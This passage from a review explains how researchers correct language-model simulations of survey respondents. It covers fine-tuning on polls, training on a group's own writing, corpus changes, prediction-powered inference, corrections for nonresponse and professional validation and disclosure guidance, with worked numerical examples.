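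To check whether the model used the group's name, Suh and colleagues prompted it to answer as one education group and compared its answers with those of real people in another. Among people, groups with similar levels of education give similar answers. The trained model reproduced this pattern, including for four education groups left out of its training, but the untrained model did not. So training had taught the model something about how education relates to opinion.

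More training data would help, but slowly. Training on a random quarter of SubPOP gave three models between 72% and 78% of the improvement they got from the full dataset. Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral 7B would need 25 times as much data to bring its OpinionQA distance from 0.096 down to 0.07. Pew runs about 20 surveys of this kind a year, so collecting that much new data would take more than 60 years.

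### How much of the gain concerns particular people

A model that learns how survey answers are usually distributed will predict a group's answers better even if it learns nothing about that group. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, separated this effect from that of learning about the group. They used a similar method to train seven models on 150 World Values Survey questions from 46 countries, then tested them on other countries and questions. Their similarity score is 1 when the predicted and real distributions are identical.

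Training raised the average score of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.613 to 0.823. But when the prompt named a randomly chosen country instead of the right one, the trained model scored 0.786. More than 80% of its improvement therefore did not depend on naming the right country. Across the seven models, this share ranged from about half to nine tenths. Some of that improvement may reflect real knowledge, because people in different countries often give similar answers.

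The training also repaired damage from post-training. Before this training, the base version of Llama 3 8B scored 0.765, far more than the Instruct version. Afterwards, the Instruct version scored 0.823, slightly more than the base version's 0.812. Suh and colleagues had less success with the chat version of Llama 2 7B, which improved but remained clearly worse than the trained base model on the General Social Survey.

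New questions were harder to predict than new countries. The trained Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 0.881 on familiar questions in eight African countries that Cao and colleagues had left out of training, but 0.783 on new questions in the same countries. All the models still made countries too similar. To represent a neglected population's views on a neglected subject, a model would need to handle new questions well and preserve the differences between countries, because there is no survey to copy from and the country's own views matter most.

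*AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023) found an even larger drop in accuracy on new questions. The study used 68,846 Americans' answers to 3,699 General Social Survey questions from 1972 to 2021, with the answer options for each question reduced to two. The language model, Alpaca-7B, only turns the wording of a question into numbers. A smaller network is trained on the real answers and learns fifty numbers for each respondent and fifty for each survey year. It combines these with the question's numbers to predict whether the person would agree.

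When Kim and Lee hid the results of a question for some years, the system's estimate of the share of people who agreed was within 5 percentage points of the actual result in 74% of cases. The system also reproduced a rise in support for same-sex marriage that other pollsters had recorded in years when the General Social Survey did not ask about it. When Kim and Lee hid a question entirely, the estimate was within 5 points in only 17.5% of cases and within 10 points in 34.3%. The survey answers are therefore most useful for filling gaps between years in which pollsters have already asked a question.

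The system was less accurate for poorer and less educated people, racial minorities and political independents. It had learned about each respondent from that person's survey answers, so the difference could have arisen without a shortage of web text by these groups. Their answers may be less consistent with one another, or follow patterns that the system captured less well. The corpus could still have contributed by shaping how Alpaca-7B represents the questions.

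### A second sample with its own gaps

Training on survey data adds a second sample of people, much better drawn than the one in the corpus but also with gaps. Muslims made up 0.7% of the respondents in one of the Pew surveys and Hindus 0.9%, so the training targets for these groups are noisy. Only 17% of the people selected for the General Social Survey in 2021 took part, compared with a historical average of 72%.

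If people who trust institutions are more willing to answer surveys, a survey might overstate trust in the courts by 4 points in every education group. A model that learned the survey perfectly would repeat the error, and would still score perfectly against any other survey with the same error. Suh and colleagues partly guarded against this by testing on a survey from a different organisation, which recruits people differently. However, people who refuse all surveys are missing from both.

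Training on surveys therefore works well to correct answers that are too uniform, but it only partly corrects mistakes about particular groups. The survey data also go out of date. Training a model on polls from 2023 gives it no information about how opinion has changed since, so people have to keep running new polls to correct it.

### Training on a group's own writing

Another approach is to train a model further on what members of a group have written. This could teach it the group's views on subjects that pollsters have never covered. But the new text, like the original corpus, leaves out people who don't write.

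In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams and colleagues compared this method with persona prompts. For the trained models, they used OpinionGPT, a set of versions of Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini model that other researchers had trained on Reddit communities where members of a group, such as Germans, answer questions. For the persona prompts, they told the original model to answer as a member of the group. They had the models answer 193 World Values Survey questions as members of ten groups, including women, conservatives and Latin Americans, and drew 500 answers to each question.

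OpinionGPT, which was trained on Reddit posts, produced totals closer to the survey than the unprompted original model's for all ten groups, and closer than those from persona prompts for eight of them. Prompted answers varied far too little and often all fell on a single option, while OpinionGPT often exaggerated disagreement within a group.

Williams and colleagues also checked which opinions went together across the groups. For example, if groups that put more weight on religion also put more weight on obedience, the two questions have a positive correlation. They calculated this correlation for every pair of questions with ordered answers, then correlated the model's values with the human values. Persona prompts scored 0.158 and OpinionGPT 0.090, while two halves of the human sample compared in the same way scored 0.999. When they grouped the questions into broad topics, the score rose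 to 0.240 for persona prompts and fell to −0.018 for OpinionGPT.

These correlations use each group's average answers, so the low scores mean that both methods got the differences between groups badly wrong. OpinionGPT may have matched the totals better largely because its answers were more spread out. Greater spread reduces the distance from a divided public's answers even if the model has learned nothing about Germans. A sharper test would check whether the German version predicts German answers better than the American version does.

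The choice of Reddit could also explain part of the failure. OpinionGPT was among the less accurate for older people and people from the Middle East, who are probably poorly represented in English-language Reddit communities. A larger model might learn more from the same posts than the one small model Williams and colleagues tested, but text written by members of a group does not necessarily represent the group well.

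### Changing the corpus

Developers could also change the text before pretraining, by filtering it less strictly, adding more of it or giving some of it more weight. Each change would correct a different part of the error.

Looser filters would restore text that the crawler had already copied. C4's blocklist disproportionately removed text in African American English, and a reconstruction of GPT-3's quality filter gave first-person writing lower scores. Keeping more of this text would help if the missing writers differ from those who remain, but it would also let in more spam and product lists. A developer could test whether the gain was worth it by training small models on differently filtered text and comparing their predictions with surveys.

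More text in under-represented languages could help with populations the corpus contains little about, but the source of the text matters as much as the amount. For instance, adding Uyghur pages from state media would teach a model more about the government's position than about Uyghur opinion.

Developers could reach people who seldom write by working with their communities, for example by paying members to record and transcribe conversations. Of these changes, only this one could add people who are missing from the web altogether. The people who sign up might be unusually talkative or politically active, so developers would need to recruit them as carefully as survey researchers do. The resulting corpus would also be small. If 10,000 people each recorded ten hours of speech at 150 words a minute, they would produce 900 million words, less than 0.01% of the size of FineWeb.

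A developer could give such a collection more weight by repeating it during training. That would move the model's default opinion towards the group's, but it would not add new writers or correct for how the existing writers differ from the rest of the group.

The closest evidence on changing the pretraining corpus comes from further training of existing models. Chu and colleagues trained BERT on more news, AceGPT's developers trained Llama 2 on more Arabic text, and Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 on state-scripted articles. Researchers compared only the first two models with surveys. None of the three projects tested looser filters, a community collection or a reweighted pretraining corpus, so they give little idea of how much these changes would improve a model's accuracy.

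A better corpus might not correct the finished assistant's errors, because post-training can hide the improvement. Developers would have to test the corpus and post-training together.

### Consent, stereotypes and the choice of population

Some people are missing from the data by choice. Publishers block crawlers, and people keep their political views off the internet. A developer who overrides these choices to make a corpus more representative takes something its owners withheld. Paying volunteers avoids this problem but costs more, and the volunteers need to know whether a company will use their words to simulate people like them.

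Kim and Lee suggest that their method could let researchers study opinions on sensitive issues without asking about them directly. That could spare respondents an uncomfortable question, but someone who refused to tell an interviewer about their sexuality or religion may not want a program to infer it from their other answers. Training on group totals, as Suh and colleagues did, avoids predictions about identifiable respondents, though it can still produce false claims about the group.

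Corrections can also strengthen stereotypes. *When Synthetic Users Fail* cites evidence that assigning a persona can make a model's output more toxic and stereotyped. Over-determination makes this more likely, because a model that relies too much on a label will exaggerate whatever it associates with it. Further training on accurate survey results might reduce the problem, but adding more text written by outsiders about a group could make it worse.

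Finally, developers have to decide whom a general model should represent. Suppose a model serves two countries, one with 90 million adults, of whom 70% support a policy, and one with 10 million, of whom 30% do. Giving every adult equal weight puts support at 66%, while giving each country equal weight puts it at 50%, and neither figure is accurate for either country. Choosing a weighting for the model's default opinion is a political decision that better data cannot settle. Predictions about a named population do not require this choice, but the model does need enough good information about each country to answer 70% for one and 30% for the other.

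## Trials of correction with a human sample

Better prompts and further training are meant to make a model less biased. A pollster can also leave the model as it is and correct its estimate of how people would answer a question. The pollster puts the question to a small random sample of real people, measures the model's average error in predicting their answers, and subtracts that error from the model's estimate for the whole population.

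Hullman, Broska and colleagues review several versions of this correction in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026). The best known is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Survey statisticians already knew the basic formula as the difference estimator, according to the title of a paper cited in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026).

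### The prediction-powered estimate

corrected estimate = model's average for the population − (model's average for the sample − sample's real average)

Suppose a pollster has a model predict answers for 10,000 profiles that match a country's adults, and the model predicts that 62% support a policy. The pollster also asks 400 randomly chosen adults and has the model predict their answers from the same kind of profile. The model predicts 60% support among the 400, but only 52% say they support the policy. The prediction for the 400 is 8 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the country is 62 − 8, or 54%.

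The 400 people's answers alone would have given an estimate of 52%. The correction adds 2 points because the model predicts less support among these 400 than in the whole population, which suggests that the sample happened to include too few supporters.

If the model's bias is the same for everyone, its size doesn't affect the corrected estimate. If the model were another 20 points too high, its two averages would be 82% and 80%, and the corrected estimate would still be 54%. The pollster doesn't need to know whether the error came from the corpus, from post-training or from the prompt.

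The method needs the profiles and the sample to come from the same population, or weights that make them match. If the 10,000 profiles included too many city residents and this raised the model's average from 62% to 66%, the corrected estimate would be 58%. The developer also must not have trained the model on the 400 people's answers, because the model's errors for them would be unusually small. The corpus can include a published poll on the same question, provided these 400 people did not take part in it.

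### How many interviews the model saves

The correction has random error of its own, because it comes from only 400 people:

variance of the estimate = variance of (answer − prediction) / 400 + variance of predictions / 10,000

If the predictions vary as much as the real answers and have a correlation of ρ with them, the variance of the difference is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of the answers. At a correlation of 0.8, this multiplier is 0.4, so the first term is as small as it would be for a plain poll of 1,000 people. With the second term added, the estimate is as precise as a plain poll of 909. At a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is 1, so the model doesn't reduce the first term. The second term then makes the estimate slightly less precise than the 400 interviews alone, equivalent to a plain poll of 385.

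A weighted version avoids this loss by relying less on a poor model:

weighted estimate = sample's real average + λ × (model's average for the population − model's average for the sample)

The weighted estimate is 54% when λ is 1, which is the plain correction, and 52% when λ is 0, which ignores the model. The pollster chooses the λ that minimises the estimate's variance. At a correlation of 0.5, that λ is about 0.48 and the estimate is about 53%. In large samples, the weighted estimate is at least as precise as an estimate from the interviews alone.

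| Correlation between predictions and answers | Worth of 400 interviews, plain correction | Worth of 400 interviews, weighted correction | Margin of error, weighted (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 909 | 1,040 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 385 | 527 | 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 244 | 416 | 4.8 |

Without the model, the margin of error would be 4.9 points.

The relevant correlation is between predictions and answers across individuals. A model that gave every person a 54% chance of supporting the policy would be exactly right about the country but add nothing to the 400 interviews, because its average would be the same for any sample. A model that was 30 points too high for everyone could add a great deal if it distinguished supporters from opponents.

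### Mixed subjects designs

*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applies prediction-powered inference to studies that combine human subjects with language models. It treats the people's answers as the standard and the model's predictions as extra data that may be informative. The effective sample size, as in the table above, is the number of people who would give an equally precise result without the model. The paper also gives a way to choose the cheapest mix of interviews and predictions for a given precision.

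Gains on real data have been small. In *Validating language models as study participants* (2025), Jessica Hullman and colleagues report that the few existing trials increased effective sample size by up to about 15%, even with far more predictions than people. A 15% gain would make 400 interviews as precise as 460, and it implies a correlation of only about 0.36 between the predictions and people's answers. They cite Broska and colleagues, who added predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas, as an example of a modest gain in precision.

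Hullman attributes this to noise in human behaviour, which means even the best possible model could predict only part of it. Current models also fall short of that limit. In Suchecki and Florès's test on Europeans, Gemini's correlation of 0.28 would make 400 interviews worth about 433, and the conventional statistical model's 0.44 would make them worth 491. The correction works with any source of predictions, so a pollster who has enough real answers to train a conventional model may have little use for a language model.

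Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, say that a typical survey response may cost several dollars and a prediction often less than a cent. If predictions correlate with responses at 0.36, adding 10,000 of them to 400 interviews would improve precision as much as 57 more interviews. The predictions would cost at most $100 at a cent or less each, while the 57 interviews would cost $285 at $5 each. The pollster would still have to pay for the first 400 interviews.

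### How many respondents a model is worth alone

When nobody has asked people the new question, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) use past questions to decide how far to trust a model. Their method puts a realistic margin of error around the model's answer instead of correcting it. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* presents this method and expands their earlier work on simulated surveys.

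Too many simulated answers make the interval around their average too narrow, and too few make it too wide to be useful. Huang and colleagues give an example in which the true figure is 40% and the simulated respondents average 60%. In that case, six answers are too few and 18 are too many. To choose the number for a new question, they simulate answers to similar questions that people have already answered. They then use the largest number of simulated answers at which the intervals still contain the human average on nearly all of those questions.

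After an adjustment for the extra width they build into the intervals, this number estimates how many real people's answers would be as informative as the model's. They tested eight models on 385 Pew opinion questions and 412 school mathematics questions, where the models simulated pupils' answers. On the opinion questions, GPT-4o was as informative as about 58 people, the most of any model. On the mathematics questions, no model was as informative as more than about 20 people. A random sample of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 points on an evenly divided question, so a pollster could not use GPT-4o to predict the result of a close referendum.

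*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* gives lower figures for much newer models, but its measure is not comparable with that of Huang and colleagues. It averages squared errors over all the answer options, while they score only the average answer on a scale and require the interval to be right on about 95% of questions.

### When the people who answer are not a random sample

The prediction-powered estimate assumes that the 400 people are a random sample, which pollsters find hard to get. At the response rates of 0.5 to 2 percent that Morris and colleagues estimate, pollsters would have to approach between 20,000 and 80,000 people to complete 400 interviews. If those who respond differ from those who don't, the correction carries that difference into the estimate.

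*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, a September 2026 paper on simulated consumer panels, adapts an established method for missing data to this problem. The researcher needs a list of everyone invited, with their traits and whether they responded. The method estimates each person's chance of responding and predicts each person's answer, using the language model's prediction as one input. It then averages this quantity over everyone invited:

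prediction + (1 if the person responded, otherwise 0) × (answer − prediction) / chance of responding

Suppose a company invites 500 younger and 500 older customers to take a survey. One fifth of the younger customers respond, and 70% of these like a product. Three fifths of the older customers respond, and 40% of these like it. If the respondents are typical of their age groups, 55% of all the customers like the product, but only 47.5% of the respondents do, because most of them are older. If a model predicts 60% for everyone, the plain correction still gives 47.5%. The new estimator counts the model's error for each younger respondent five times and for each older respondent 1.67 times, and gives 55%.

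Now suppose that younger customers who like the product are also more likely to respond, so that 80% of younger respondents like it but only 70% of younger customers do. The estimate rises to 60%. The company can't detect the error from its data, because it has no answers from customers who didn't respond. The estimate again relies on the within-group assumption from sampling theory, applied here to the people who answer the survey instead of those who write the corpus.

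In the paper's simulations, when response depended only on recorded traits, the bias stayed below 0.03 as long as either the response chances or the predicted answers came from a correct model. Intervals meant to contain the truth 95% of the time did so only 88% to 94% of the time in some of these tests. When response depended on the missing answers, the bias was about 0.233 and the intervals almost never contained the truth. Tests on real answers, some of which the researchers had hidden, showed the same contrast.

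The estimator also fails if some kinds of people never respond, because researchers cannot measure the errors in the estimates for those people. The paper therefore advises abandoning the synthetic estimate when the data needed to correct it are missing.

### Groups that the model predicts badly

The correction helps a badly predicted group least when the model's predictions do not track differences among its members. The same paper reports that in the first silicon sampling study, by Argyle and colleagues, GPT-3's predictions of the vote correlated with people's answers at 0.90 to 0.94 overall but at about 0.02 for political independents in 2020. Most of the overall accuracy came from knowing a person's party, which did not help predict the votes of independents. With a correlation that low, the model would save a pollster practically no interviews with independents.

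The human sample also includes few members of small groups. If a minority makes up 10% of the population, about 40 of the 400 people sampled belong to it, and their answers alone have a margin of error of about 15 points. Even a correlation of 0.5 between the model's answers and theirs within the group would reduce this only to 13 or 14 points.

Applying the national correction to a group can make the group's estimate worse. Suppose the model overstates support by 10 points among a majority that makes up 90% of the population, and understates it by 10 points among the remaining 10%. Its average error is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10, or 8 points. Subtracting 8 points from both figures corrects the national estimate but leaves the majority 2 points too high and the minority 18 points too low. The paper on consumer panels cites a real example from Krsteski and colleagues, in which a correction for the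 whole population reduced the bias for non-Hispanic white people by 44.7% but increased it for women by 58.5%.

Researchers can correct each group's estimate with its own members' answers and interview more people in the groups that the model predicts poorly. Hullman and colleagues describe a version of this correction called design-based supervised learning, which works even when people have different chances of being selected for an interview, as long as the researcher knows those chances. If a model predicts a group badly because the group's members wrote little of the corpus, the corrected estimate need not be biased against them, but the pollster has to pay for more interviews to make it precise.

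### Old corrections and new questions

A model's error on one question is a poor guide to its error on another, so a pollster who measured the error once and reused the correction would save much more but could make other estimates worse. If a model overstates support for a carbon tax by 8 points and understates support for a border wall by 5, subtracting 8 points from the border wall estimate would leave it 13 points too low.

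Kim and Cho tried a reusable correction on their simulated Koreans. They learned it from 30% of the real survey respondents, roughly 2,600 people, and applied it to the rest. The average error for groups defined by sex and age fell from 18.3 to 4.9 percentage points for Gemini and from 15.1 to 4.4 for EXAONE. But the answers of the 30%, used without any model, had an error of only 3.6 points.

The corrected panel was more accurate than a good estimate from real answers alone only when there were fewer than about 250 to 860 real answers, depending on the model. Even then, the improvement was at most 2.3 points. The correction reduced the raw error in the next year's survey but did not beat simple alternatives such as reusing the previous year's results. Kim and Cho conclude that synthetic panels cannot replace surveys in this setting.

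Checking the model on old questions first is not enough either, because its training data may include the results. In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) require "no training leakage", meaning no overlap between the model's training data and the researcher's sample.

Researchers who check language models only against known effects can also miss false positives. Hullman and colleagues describe a test in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects from 156 published studies, but also found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases in which people had shown none.

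A pollster with a fixed list of questions can check the model more soundly by putting a random sample of them to real people. If a firm wants predictions for 200 questions, testing 40 chosen at random would give a fair estimate of the model's average accuracy across all 200. The results would not correct the other 160 answers, because the firm would still not know which of them were too high.

### Professional advice on validation

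The guidance from the American Association for Public Opinion Research treats each use of a model as a separate claim to test. Rothschild and colleagues ask researchers to check four things:

- Validity: whether the simulated answers are realistic for the population. Warning signs include answer options that don't exist and contradictory answers from the same simulated person.
- Performance: how accurate the answers are, by a standard set before the model is put to use. For predictions, the test data should come from real members of the target population answering the question at hand.
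- Sensitivity: whether the conclusions survive a reworded prompt or a different model.
- Reliability: whether the same procedure gives the same results later. Developers update their models without notice, so researchers should rerun a fixed set of test questions.

When a sample mixes human and synthetic respondents, they recommend prediction-powered inference for calculating the uncertainty.

D'Ecclesiis and colleagues propose testing a model according to how its answers will be used. Someone filling in missing answers needs accurate predictions for individuals. Someone reporting percentages needs the right distribution of answers, and someone comparing groups needs the right differences between them. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues give no overall score, because a high score for one purpose could hide a failure at another. In their data on Europeans' attitudes to AI, several models put age and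 education groups in roughly the right order on general attitudes. The same models could be far off on the level of support, and opinions about specific uses of AI at work were particularly hard to reproduce. A researcher could use such results to decide which groups to study first, but could not rely on them for published percentages.

Rothschild and colleagues would require researchers to disclose what the AI did, whether and how people checked its output, and how many humans answered. Researchers would have to label simulated answers as such, and could not call simulated respondents "participants" or AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey". They would not have to report the number of simulated respondents, which is almost no guide to accuracy. As of May 2026, the association's members had yet to vote on these requirements. For studies that others should be able to reproduce, the task force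 also wants researchers to report the model, the prompts and the dates of use, and it urges journals to require these details.

Under the rules, the publisher of the poll that added 114 AI agents to 373 people would have to report 373 human respondents and describe the agents separately. If the agents overstated support for a policy by 8 points, counting them as people would raise the poll's result by almost 2 points, whereas a prediction-powered estimate would remove the error.

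Under these rules, there is a reasonable case for adding synthetic respondents to a human sample. The weighted correction keeps the model's bias out of the estimate, and a pollster with a large random sample risks little beyond the cost of the predictions. But the gains have been small, and the checks and corrections require the interviews that simulation was supposed to replace. If nobody can reach a group, nobody can measure the model's bias for that group or correct it, so a vendor's simulated sample of the group would remain a guess even if the vendor fully disclosed its methods.
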